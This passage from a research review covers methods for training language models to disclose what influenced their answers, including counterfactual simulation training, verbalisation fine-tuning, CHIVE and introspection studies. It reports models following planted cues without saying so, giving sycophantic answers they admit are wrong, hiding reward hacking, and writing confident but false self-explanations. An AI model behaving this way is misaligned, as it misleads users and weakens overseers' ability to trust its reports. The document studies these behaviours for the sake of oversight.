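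Before training, the model mentions the user's opinion in its reasoning for the second answer, but not as a reason for that answer. It argues that eating the donut was a minor matter and probably not unacceptable. A simulator relying on this argument would predict the same answer without the user's remark. (Hase and Potts write that the reasoning doesn't mention the opinion at all, but the output they print does.) After training, the model writes that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes. It then adds, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answers no.

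The reward depends only on disclosure, not on whether the answer is right or whether the cue affected it. In one example, the question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a planted comment marks "four times as much" as correct. The trained model works out that the pull would only double and says the comment "seems wrong physically", but gives the comment's answer anyway. An overseer can now see the problem, but anyone who uses only the answer still gets a wrong one.

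Nor does the method guarantee that the model stays exactly as easy to sway, because the loss covers the answer as well as the reasoning. The reward of 5 usually goes to cases in which the cue changed the answer, since those are the cases that the outcome-only simulator gets wrong. Training on them makes the reasoning more open about the cue, but also makes the swayed answer itself more probable. Hase and Potts found that a reward above 5 could make the model follow cues more often and a lower one could make it follow them less. They chose 5 because it kept the rate roughly constant in the larger models. (A later section takes up the general problem of behaviour that shifts during training.)

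The form of the new reasoning comes partly from the experimenters, who instructed that a swayed answer be rewritten to argue first for the answer the model gives without the cue, then state that the cue changes it. The donut reasoning follows this pattern exactly. It correctly predicts what the model would do without the user's remark, but this doesn't show that the untrained model first settled on yes and then changed its answer. The trained model may also work out whether a cue matters by answering the question as if the cue were absent. That would still be useful to a reader, but it is a different skill from remembering or observing what caused an answer.

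### Measuring disclosure with the G-mean

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well the simulator detects a cue's influence, because most cues leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the branch manager's remark appears on 100 loan applications and changes the model's decision on 10 of them. A simulator that always predicts "no change" is right 90 times but detects none of the 10 changed decisions.

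Two other rates separate the two kinds of success. Recall is the share of swayed decisions that the simulator identifies. Specificity is the share of unswayed decisions that it correctly leaves alone, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The G-mean is their geometric mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

| Simulator | Swayed decisions found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Accuracy (%) | G-mean (%) |
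|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no change" | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Uses informative reasoning | 8 | 9 | 89 | 85 |

The useless simulator has slightly higher accuracy, but its G-mean is 0, while the second simulator's is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. A simulator that always predicted a change would also score 0, since its specificity would be 0. For the same reason, the model can't raise the score by writing reasoning that attributes its answer to the cue every time.

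Accuracy is also a flawed measure of training because it rises if the model stops following cues, which makes "no change" a better guess. The G-mean doesn't depend directly on how common swayed answers are, but for the same reason it can be high even when many alarms are false. In the example, 9 of the second simulator's 17 alarms are false, which matters to an auditor who has to investigate each one.

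### Large gains on planted cues

Hase and Potts ran the main experiments on gpt-oss-120b, with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the simulator. They used SNLI, two parts of ETHICS, and professional law questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. One part of ETHICS covers everyday conduct, as in the donut question, and the other covers whether a stated reason justifies a decision. Every question had two options, so if the simulator detects that a cue changed the answer, it can infer what the answer would have been without the cue. This makes its task easier than it would be in open conversation.

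With cue pairs, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points across the four datasets. The outcome-only simulator's score barely changed, so the gains came from the reasoning and not from answers becoming easier to guess. On SNLI, with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulator, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, which gives a G-mean of about 92 per cent by the formula above.

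A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is low when cues often change the answer, as the training cues did on 35 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. If cues changed only 1 answer in 100, the same rates would produce more than three false alarms for every true alarm. Answers also changed on 16 per cent of questions with the test cues, but some of those changes may have been due to chance. When gpt-oss-120b answered the same MMLU question twice without a cue, its answers differed 4 per cent of the time.

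The skill carried over to the unseen cues and to new kinds of question. Hase and Potts trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on MMLU questions with cues and tested it on three other datasets.

| Questions | G-mean before (%) | G-mean after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, used in training | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| ARC, science questions | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| ETHICS, everyday conduct | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA, medical board exams | 24.7 | 71.8 |

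The model had learned something more general than how to comment on cues in one kind of exam question. However, every cue was still a conspicuous remark or mark in the prompt that favoured one option.

Larger models generally gained more from training. With unseen cues on MMLU, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B-A22B both started with a G-mean of 35 per cent, so the larger model was initially no better at reporting what had influenced it. Training raised the smaller model to 61 per cent and the larger one to 70. However, the 235-billion-parameter model didn't clearly beat the 30-billion one, which reported more of the real influences but also more false ones.

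### Small gains on related questions

The generic pairs are a harder test and closer to what an auditor needs. On these pairs, training raised the simulator's accuracy on SNLI by only about 2 points, and not all of that gain came from better reasoning. The accuracy gap between the simulators with and without the reasoning widened from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on the ETHICS questions about justification.

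On the other two datasets, everyday conduct and law, the simulator improved because the answers had become easier to guess, not because the reasoning was better. On MMLU, both simulators became slightly less accurate. Hase and Potts suspect that this kind of training suits questions that require judgement better than questions about isolated facts. MMLU also left less room to improve, because it was harder to find related questions on which the two models disagreed.

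A slight change in a model's reasoning can make its answers easier to predict, as an SNLI example shows. The premise is that a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the question is whether this implies that he is hiking. The model answers no. It also answers no to a related question in which he is standing on a mountain trail. Before training, the model's reasoning on the first question suggested that he might be on a street, and the simulator wrongly predicted that the trail would change the answer. After training, the reasoning suggested that he might merely be standing, which could also be true on a trail, and the simulator predicted the second answer correctly.

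The second reason is better because it holds in both cases. But the improvement comes from a few words, and one pair isn't enough to tell whether the model now describes a stable rule or just happened to mention a more useful possibility.

Another experiment may explain why the generic gains are so small. Hase and Potts reversed the cue pairs, so that the original question had no cue and the counterfactual did. To help the simulator, the reasoning had to describe how the model would treat a cue that wasn't there, but the original question didn't indicate which cue that would be. If the reasoning discussed a comment marking the correct answer and the counterfactual contained a professor's opinion, it didn't help the simulator.

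In the usual setup, the cue is visible in the input, so it is clear what the model has to explain. A related question can change almost any detail, and no short chain of thought can cover every possibility. The bank's model can likewise learn to report the effect of the manager's remark, but if the next application might differ in income, postcode or age, it is unclear which of these it should mention.

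Hase and Potts trained separate models on cue pairs and generic pairs, and training on one kind didn't help with the other. A model that learns to report planted influences reliably may therefore be no more predictable on ordinary questions. Hase and Potts suggest that broad coverage may require a wide variety of training data.

### Cues that argue against an answer

Hase and Potts also wrote four cues that point away from an option, including a professor's statement that the answer is not B and a comment that marks an option as incorrect. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on these cues and tested it on new MMLU questions with the same cues. The G-mean rose only from 53 to 57 per cent, whereas training on cues that favour an option raised it from 34 to 72 per cent.

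The negative cues were nearly as influential, changing 18 per cent of answers compared with 22 per cent. The model also learned the training examples perfectly, so the rewritten examples seem to have been adequate, but it failed to generalise to new questions. Hase and Potts connect this failure with earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

The result is odd because each question has only two options, so "not B" carries the same information as "A". A model that had learned in general to report whatever moved its answer should have reported both kinds of cue. Instead, the model seems to have learned something tied to the form of the cue. Cheah and colleagues found similarly weak transfer between inserted words and inserted opinions.

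### Prompting and pure reinforcement learning

Hase and Potts tested whether instructions alone could make a model's explanations as predictive as training does. They gave Qwen3-235B-A22B four alternative instructions. One asked it to reason from general principles, one to give an exhaustive account, and one to be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The fourth described the test, including the simulator and the changed question. It worked best, raising the G-mean on MMLU by 11.1 points, while training raised it by 35.9. So the model could already report some influences on its answers when the prompt described the test. For gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning style hardly responds to instructions, they varied the amount of reasoning instead. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and training beat the best setting by 35 points.

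Much of the method's efficiency comes from the rewriting step, which immediately supplies a good example to reinforce. In a version without this step, called pure reinforcement learning, the model writes eight chains of thought per question and learns from whichever ones score well. If none of the eight discloses the influence, the model has no good example to learn from.

| Measure, MMLU with cues | With rewriting | Pure reinforcement learning |
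|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| G-mean on unseen cues | 81% | About 67% |
| Average reasoning length, from 137 words | 133 words | 187 words |

This was the most favourable comparison for reinforcement learning that Hase and Potts could find. They let the simulator reason before predicting, which helped reinforcement learning considerably but made little difference to the version with rewriting. The extra length probably arises because the untrained model's longer reasoning is more likely to mention the cue, so reinforcement learning favours length along with disclosure. However, explanations became shorter in the training by Cheah and colleagues, whose reward also penalised irrelevant mentions.

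Rewriting is also limited because somebody must know what a good rewrite looks like. This is easy with a planted cue, and nearly every rewrite succeeds. For generic pairs, the success rate levels off at 70 to 80 per cent after ten attempts, so the method also samples 16 chains of thought for them.

### Verbalisation fine-tuning

The closest earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning, also rewrites reasoning, but it does so to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to make it easier to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward works. They reasoned that nobody can remove every such flaw, so they taught the model to state when it exploits one.

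Llama 3.1 8B answered MMLU questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. When the cue changed Llama's answer and the reasoning didn't acknowledge it, Claude 4 Sonnet edited its reasoning from the run without the cue, making as few changes as possible to add the cue's influence and switch to the cued answer. Llama then trained on the edited text. When the cue had no effect, Llama trained on its ordinary reasoning.

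Turpin and colleagues then trained the model using reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward, which rewarded the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. For comparison, they did the same with an untreated model and with one they had first trained to ignore cues. The table shows averages for the five cues that the preparatory training hadn't included.

| Preparation | Influence disclosed before RL (%) | Influence disclosed after RL (%) | Undetected hacks after RL (%) |
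|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 88 |
| Training to ignore cues | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43 | 94 | 6 |

The last column is the share of all responses that followed the cue without disclosing it. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues almost every time, so they differed only in how often they disclosed them. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore cues had the best result, with 2.5 per cent of responses showing an undisclosed influence, compared with 6 per cent for verbalisation fine-tuning. The flawed reward then taught it to follow cues again, and its reasoning almost never mentioned them. Resisting the cues meant losing reward, whereas disclosing them did not.

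The 94 per cent figure can mislead, because by the end of reinforcement learning the model followed cues almost every time and also mentioned them almost every time, so blanket disclosure was nearly always correct. Earlier in training, when the model still sometimes didn't follow the cue, the average of recall and specificity peaked at 77 per cent, where 50 is chance. It later fell to 57. The disclosures also became less informative. At first the model mostly named both the cued answer and the one its analysis supported. Later it tended to mention only that there was a hint, which alerts an overseer but doesn't let anyone predict what the model would have answered without the hint.

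Counterfactual simulation training, by Hase and Potts, judges a model's reasoning by whether a simulator can use it to predict the answer the model would give without the cue. In verbalisation fine-tuning, a judge model instead decides whether the reasoning presents the cue as a significant reason for the answer. Hase and Potts also train the model to avoid failed examples, and they repeat the process as the model changes. When they compared the two methods on gpt-oss-120b with MMLU, the model trained with theirs disclosed more of the real influences on its answers and claimed fewer false ones, on both familiar and unseen cues.

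That comparison favours the newer method on its own test. In it, Hase and Potts describe verbalisation fine-tuning as supervised training, but Turpin and colleagues saw the largest rise in disclosure during the reinforcement learning that followed. Hase and Potts also did not repeat the experiment with a flawed reward, so it is unclear whether the openness their method produces would persist through later training that rewards a model for following cues.

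### The cost to accuracy

Counterfactual simulation training usually lowered the task model's accuracy by 1 or 2 points. The reward gives no credit for correct answers, and Hase and Potts expect that adding some would remove the loss. They also trained gpt-oss-120b on ARC science questions and then tested it on harder science questions, where reasoning helps a great deal. Accuracy went from 90.2 to 90.1 per cent, while the G-mean rose from 61.3 to 83.7. The loss of accuracy therefore seems small, at least on multiple-choice questions.

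A more serious reservation is that the planted cues don't represent any particular danger. Hase and Potts call them somewhat artificial and say they work better for studying faithfulness than as a benchmark for monitoring. A fabricated answer key is easy to notice and name. But many influences that an auditor at the bank would care about, such as a slight preference for some postcodes, don't involve anything unusual in the prompt that a model could mention.

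### Later methods with related aims

Later studies have mostly tried related forms of training rather than repeating this one. In Pres and colleagues' Self-CTRL method, the model describes how it behaves across a whole class of inputs instead of explaining a single answer. It writes the description and produces the behaviour in separate contexts, and the training can update only the descriptions. Counterfactual simulation training can't separate the two as cleanly, because its examples contain both the reasoning and the answer.

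Pres and colleagues first tested this on a task where they could check the model's descriptions exactly. A language model learned to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the probability. For another 40, it was rewarded for stating a probability that made its own flips likely. It had no training in stating probabilities for the remaining ten. For those ten, the R² between its stated probabilities and its actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained on the true probabilities for the other 90 coins did about as well. Ten coins is a small sample, but the result is evidence that a model can learn to describe a tendency in its behaviour that nobody had described to it.

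They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write rules for when it refuses requests in categories such as hate speech. A separate auditor model used these rules to predict refusals on new requests, and its score rose from 36 to 92 per cent after training. This gain is far larger than the one Hase and Potts found on generic questions, but the tasks differ. Here the auditor only has to predict whether the model will refuse, and the model is asked directly for the conditions under which it will.

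*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which used another form of training, also found that models can disclose an influence without resisting it. The experimenters trained models on mathematics problems and added wrong hints only at test time. The trained models still followed the hints, but their reasoning showed the hints' influence. Results are less encouraging for behaviour that experimenters did not plant. In *Would this change your answer?*, training made explanations more useful to weak simulators but misleading to strong ones.

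## Training on causes found in ordinary use

An experimenter who plants a cue can remove it to find out whether it mattered, but for most odd behaviour nobody knows in advance what to remove. If the bank's model turns down an applicant with a good income, savings and a long credit history, the cause could be any detail of the application or the wording of the bank's instructions, and an auditor would have to search for it.

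In August 2026, Adam Karvonen and colleagues described an automated version of this search, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in *Would this change your answer?*. One language model, the investigator, looks for strange behaviour in another model's responses and edits the prompts to find out what causes it. The results can serve as a test of explanations and as training data.

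### How CHIVE finds a cause

The prompts come mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The task model answers each prompt 30 times, or 10 times when the data is for training. The investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behaviour. The question stays the same throughout the investigation, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable.

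The investigator then tests possible causes by editing the prompt. The task model answers each new version another 30 times, and a separate model applies the fixed question to every response. An investigation usually includes 5 to 15 such experiments. A judge model then checks how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline discards weakly supported cases. Each investigation costs one or two dollars, so Karvonen and colleagues could run 28,330 for one of their training sets.

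In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names, max and min, suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma apparently gave them more weight than the arithmetic. The table shows some of the other edits.

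| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error (of 30) | Change in points | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | – | – |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 | −83 | True |
| Rename only max, to a | 5 | −70 | True |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 13 | −43 | Dropped |
| Rename max and min to upper and lower | 17 | −30 | Dropped |
| Add a comment saying what the parameters do | 22 | −13 | False |
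| Show the function without the rest of the script | 28 | +7 | False |

The last column shows how CHIVE turns measurements into labels. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Changes in between produce no claim, which reduces the number of labels that are wrong by chance. Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The false ones are hard to dismiss because they come from causes the investigator thought worth testing.

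The investigator also writes a report explaining the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues base all their labels on the measured rates because they expect many of the reports to be partly wrong. In the report on randomNum, for example, the investigator rejects the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug in order to stay helpful. But asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate, so the idea may be partly true.

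Some of the causes would be hard to guess from a model's own reasoning. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, Qwen chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning included the statement that the show had been a big hit. When the show was last, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30. The show's position affected the choice, although nobody had planted it as a cue.

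Karvonen and colleagues limited the test set to claims with a concrete cause, an edit that changed one thing at a time, and an effect that reappeared when another agent made the same edit. This left out many messier cases, so results on this set apply to behaviour with a fairly clean cause.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on two separate tasks. In the prediction task, the model receives one of its own past conversations and a claim about it, and answers yes or no. For example, Gemma would be asked whether renaming the parameters would change its description of randomNum. The training sets contained about 37,000 claims for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger one, half of them true.

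Opus investigated the smaller model, so some of that model's improvement could come from learning which causes a more capable model rates as likely. The larger model investigated itself, which rules this out for that model.

Both models improved substantially on new investigations. They also improved on prompts from PETRI, a tool in which one model leads another through long conversations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a simulator scores a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). On every set, the trained models scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations and claims but had no training on the two models' behaviour.

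Without the quality filters, the trained models did slightly better than Opus on WildChat, the smaller by 0.015 and the larger by 0.033. Their advantage was mainly on claims with vague causes, where an outside reader can probably infer less from the conversation.

The models also had to say whether removing a planted cue would change their answer, although their training had not targeted such cues. In one test, the cue was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The other test used exam questions with cues like those Hase and Potts used. The table shows how often each model said removing the cue would change its answer when this was true ("found") and when it was false ("false alarms").

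| Task model and cue | Found before training (%) | Found after (%) | False alarms before (%) | False alarms after (%) | Opus 4.8: found / false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 | 82 | 100 | 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99 | 83 | 99 | 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 32 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 62 / 3 |

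Before training, the smaller model almost always answered yes and the larger one hardly ever did. After training, the smaller model could tell when the cue had mattered on opinion questions, and did so better than Opus, but it still wrongly answered yes on more than half of the exam questions where the cue hadn't mattered. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, though Karvonen and colleagues note that it ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

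Hase and Potts had found no such transfer between ordinary questions and planted cues. Training on varied, naturally occurring causes did transfer, which supports their suggestion that broad coverage needs varied data.

The practical benefit is limited so far. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so, as Karvonen and colleagues say, a yes-or-no prediction is not useful in itself. A reader also has to propose the right edit before the model can predict its effect, whereas the auditor at the bank would prefer an explanation that names a cause nobody had thought of.

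### Writing the explanation

In the second training task, the model sees its own conversation and a question about why it behaved as it did, and learns to reproduce the investigator's report. The report lists the supported causes, the experiments behind them and the hypotheses that failed. Training on a short paragraph naming the cause worked about as well, though Karvonen and colleagues had hoped that writing the full report might help the model reason about itself.

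On planted cues, training improved the accuracy of the larger model's explanations but not the smaller model's. A judge model checked whether each explanation attributed the answer to the cue, and counted it as correct if the cue had changed the answer. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent, compared with 64 for Opus. The smaller model had almost never attributed its answer to the cue before training. Afterwards, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82 per cent of the cases where it hadn't.

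The other test measured counterfactual simulatability. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, judged the claims from new investigations with and without the model's explanation. Before training, neither model's explanations helped. After training, the explanations made the weaker simulators more accurate and the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong. Strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation could make them change a correct answer.

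This training would have looked successful if it had been tested with only the weakest simulators. An explanation can raise a weak simulator's score by supplying a reasonable guess that a stronger simulator would have made anyway. A test with strong simulators is therefore closer to what a capable overseer needs.

The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the models were trained on the simulatability score. They learned to imitate reports, and nothing in the training penalised an explanation for leading a simulator to the wrong prediction. The reports are full of measured results, such as the error rate when the parameters are called "upper" and "lower". A model explaining a new case has run no experiments, so it can only imitate this style by guessing the results. This guessing may cause much of the false confidence.

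Karvonen and colleagues also think the tests may understate what the models learned. Most training conversations were long and had several plausible causes, whereas the conversations with planted cues were short and had one obvious cause. In the simulatability test, an explanation can be largely right without settling the claim in question, so a weak simulator may fail to draw the right inference from it. A strong simulator leaves little room for explanations to improve its predictions.

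To measure correctness more directly, Karvonen and colleagues selected cases with a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. All the models trained on reports improved. But the same pipeline had produced both the training reports and the correct answers, so the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence. A model could also mention the trigger and still be wrong about what would happen without it.

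Untrained models' explanations did help predict the models' behaviour in the study by Mayne and colleagues, but each case was a short list of features. Naming the most important features in such a list is probably easier than finding the phrase in a long conversation that caused an unusual response.

### Tools that read activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They could in principle reveal a cause that appears in neither the conversation nor the model's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate activations into words: activation oracles, which answer questions about them; natural-language autoencoders, which describe them; and sparse autoencoders, which break them down into labelled features.

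None of the tools helped Opus 4.8 judge claims about Gemma. Opus's AUROC was 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the simulator, the natural-language autoencoder lowered AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools often detected both the edited detail and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them. A judge model checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found a statement of the cause for only three. In one case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

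The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find quirks that experimenters deliberately trained into models. Such a quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that isn't in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

### Self-knowledge or learned facts

A model can predict its own behaviour well without any special knowledge of itself. Suppose the bank's model is trained on thousands of records of its own loan decisions. It might learn that it usually rejects applicants with short credit histories, but an outside analyst could learn the same from the records. The model has privileged access only if it has information about itself that an observer with the same records would lack.

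*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model can. Both models train on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then predict how the first model will behave on new tasks. If the first model does better, it must be using something that the examples don't contain.

The questions were about simple properties of short answers. For example, a model might be given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and have to predict the second letter of its continuation without writing the continuation first. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time,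 and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o barely improved at predicting Llama after about 10,000 training examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. It may internally produce the continuation "Fuji" and then read off the letter "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they could not produce the whole story internally before answering. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared on questions about whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change the answer. On these questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

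In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B learned to predict changes in its own answers much more accurately than Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict them. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained both models to say whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. After training, Qwen was completely right 83.4 per cent of the time and Llama 58.1 per cent. In another experiment, they copied activations from one run of Qwen into another and trained both models to predict the effect on Qwen's output. Qwen scored 64.0 per cent and Llama 54.1 per cent.

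Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with CHIVE claims and the same two model families. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained fresh copies of both on the same number of claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

They offer two possible reasons why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that appears only with some models and tasks. Or varied behaviour may require more training data, because a model has to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any inside information. With one kind of hint, it can learn the general pattern quickly.

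Self-simulation suggests another reason. In Li and colleagues' task, Qwen can answer the exam question as if the hint were absent by producing a single letter, whereas Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. A CHIVE claim is about how often something happens in whole responses to an edited prompt. To judge the claim, the model would have to simulate many long responses before giving its one-word answer, which it probably can't do. This doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage with hints, though.

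The test can also miss privileged access when outsiders already predict well. Opus matched the trained models just by reading the conversations. Many of the causes that CHIVE finds may therefore affect most language models in similar ways, in which case inside knowledge would add little.

#### Explanations from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested models without this training, replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The simulators belonged to neither model's family. In all five families tested, the models' own explanations gave a higher normalised simulatability gain than the replacements, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5.

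For Claude 4.5, the gain was 30.2 per cent with the model's own explanations and 28.0 per cent with those of other models. Most of what helped the simulators could therefore have come from any capable model that agreed with the answer.

This result is compatible with the null result for CHIVE because the outside models in the CHIVE experiment had been trained on thousands of examples of the task model's behaviour, while those in the study by Mayne and colleagues had not. Some of the 1.7 to 4.3 point advantage might disappear if the outside models were first trained in the same way. Some might also come from the reasoning that a model writes before its explanation, which the other models didn't see. The Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest but still clear.

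#### What an advantage would mean

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that even when a model clearly predicts itself better than it predicts another model, the reason may be only that the two models differ. If Llama associates "Mount" with "Fuji", the association can help it predict its own continuation even if it doesn't observe its internal state.

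A result from Li and colleagues fits this reading. When they trained models to describe what Llama 3.1 8B's internal features represent, the older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, scoring 77.0 against 76.2 out of 100. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model but with less similar activations, did worse. Performance depended on similarity to Llama 3.1 8B. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, no better than that of other models.

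Another test, which needs no second model, is to change a model's behaviour and see whether its predictions about itself change too. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training the model on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

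Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour while holding that behaviour nearly fixed. Where the behaviour still shifted, the model's explanations of how hints affected its exam answers matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. Memorisation is a hard way to explain this, because the training explanations described the old behaviour. But each model in the study learned to explain only one narrow kind of cue.

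The largest reported advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The experimenters gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as assistant. The observer first learned from examples. It then trained by reinforcement learning, partly on CHIVE data, with a reward for predicting how often a behaviour would occur after an edit:

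reward = 1 − (predicted rate − measured rate)²

If the behaviour occurs in 20 per cent of responses, a prediction of 20 per cent earns a reward of 1 and a prediction of 80 per cent earns 0.64. This rewards accurate predictions directly, unlike imitating reports. The reinforcement learning also used multiple-choice questions. It raised the observer's average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when the observer reasoned before answering. The tests included detecting flattery, lies and cheating on programming tasks.

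The observer scored even higher, 0.907, when it answered immediately. Two larger models trained on the same examples scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This gap of more than 0.2 probably exaggerates how much privileged access the observer gains by sharing the assistant's weights, because the two larger models were poor representatives of what an outside observer can do. GLM-5.3, an outside model with no such training, scored 0.828 by reading the conversations.

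The experimenters leave open whether the observer introspects or has only learned a good model of the assistant. The observer's training labels all came from visible behaviour, so they can't show whether it could report an internal state that never affects the output. The experimenters suggest testing this by changing the model's internal states directly and checking whether its reports change with them.

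## Ways the score can rise without a better explanation

Training that rewards correct predictions usually produces more of them, but not always because the explanations have improved. The explanations may leak the answer, a problem that leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) and tests on changed inputs both partly address. The simulator may also be able to predict the answer without the explanation, or it may share a code with the explainer that nobody else can read. The model's behaviour may change to fit its explanations. Or the explanation may omit a cause that the test never varies.

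### When the simulator ignores the explanation

A simulator can predict many loan refusals from how banks usually lend, without using the model's explanation. If its predictions would be the same with any explanation, a high score is no evidence that the explanation is good.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sets out an inexpensive way to compare explanation methods, using a language model as the simulator. The methods explain classifiers, such as a model that reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation. Each explanation lists concepts, which are recurring patterns in the classifier's internal activity. One version describes each concept with the five words that activate it most strongly and rates how much the concept counts towards a class.

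The simulator first reads a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter for each class. It next sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. It then predicts the classifier's output for new texts without any explanations. This resembles the student test of Pruthi and colleagues, except that the simulator learns from its prompt and needs no training. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about seven dollars.

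Poché and colleagues repeated this procedure in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) and extended it to highlighted words and written explanations. As a control, they gave the simulator only the task description and the class names. It still scored above 0.7 out of 1 on several datasets.

Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always named the correct class would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, the actual simulator had to reproduce at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). It was given none of the classifier's predictions, so the two models probably misclassified many of the same difficult texts.

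Explanations helped three of the four simulators only slightly, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the opposite pattern. On a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for dentists consisted of words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another's consisted of academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

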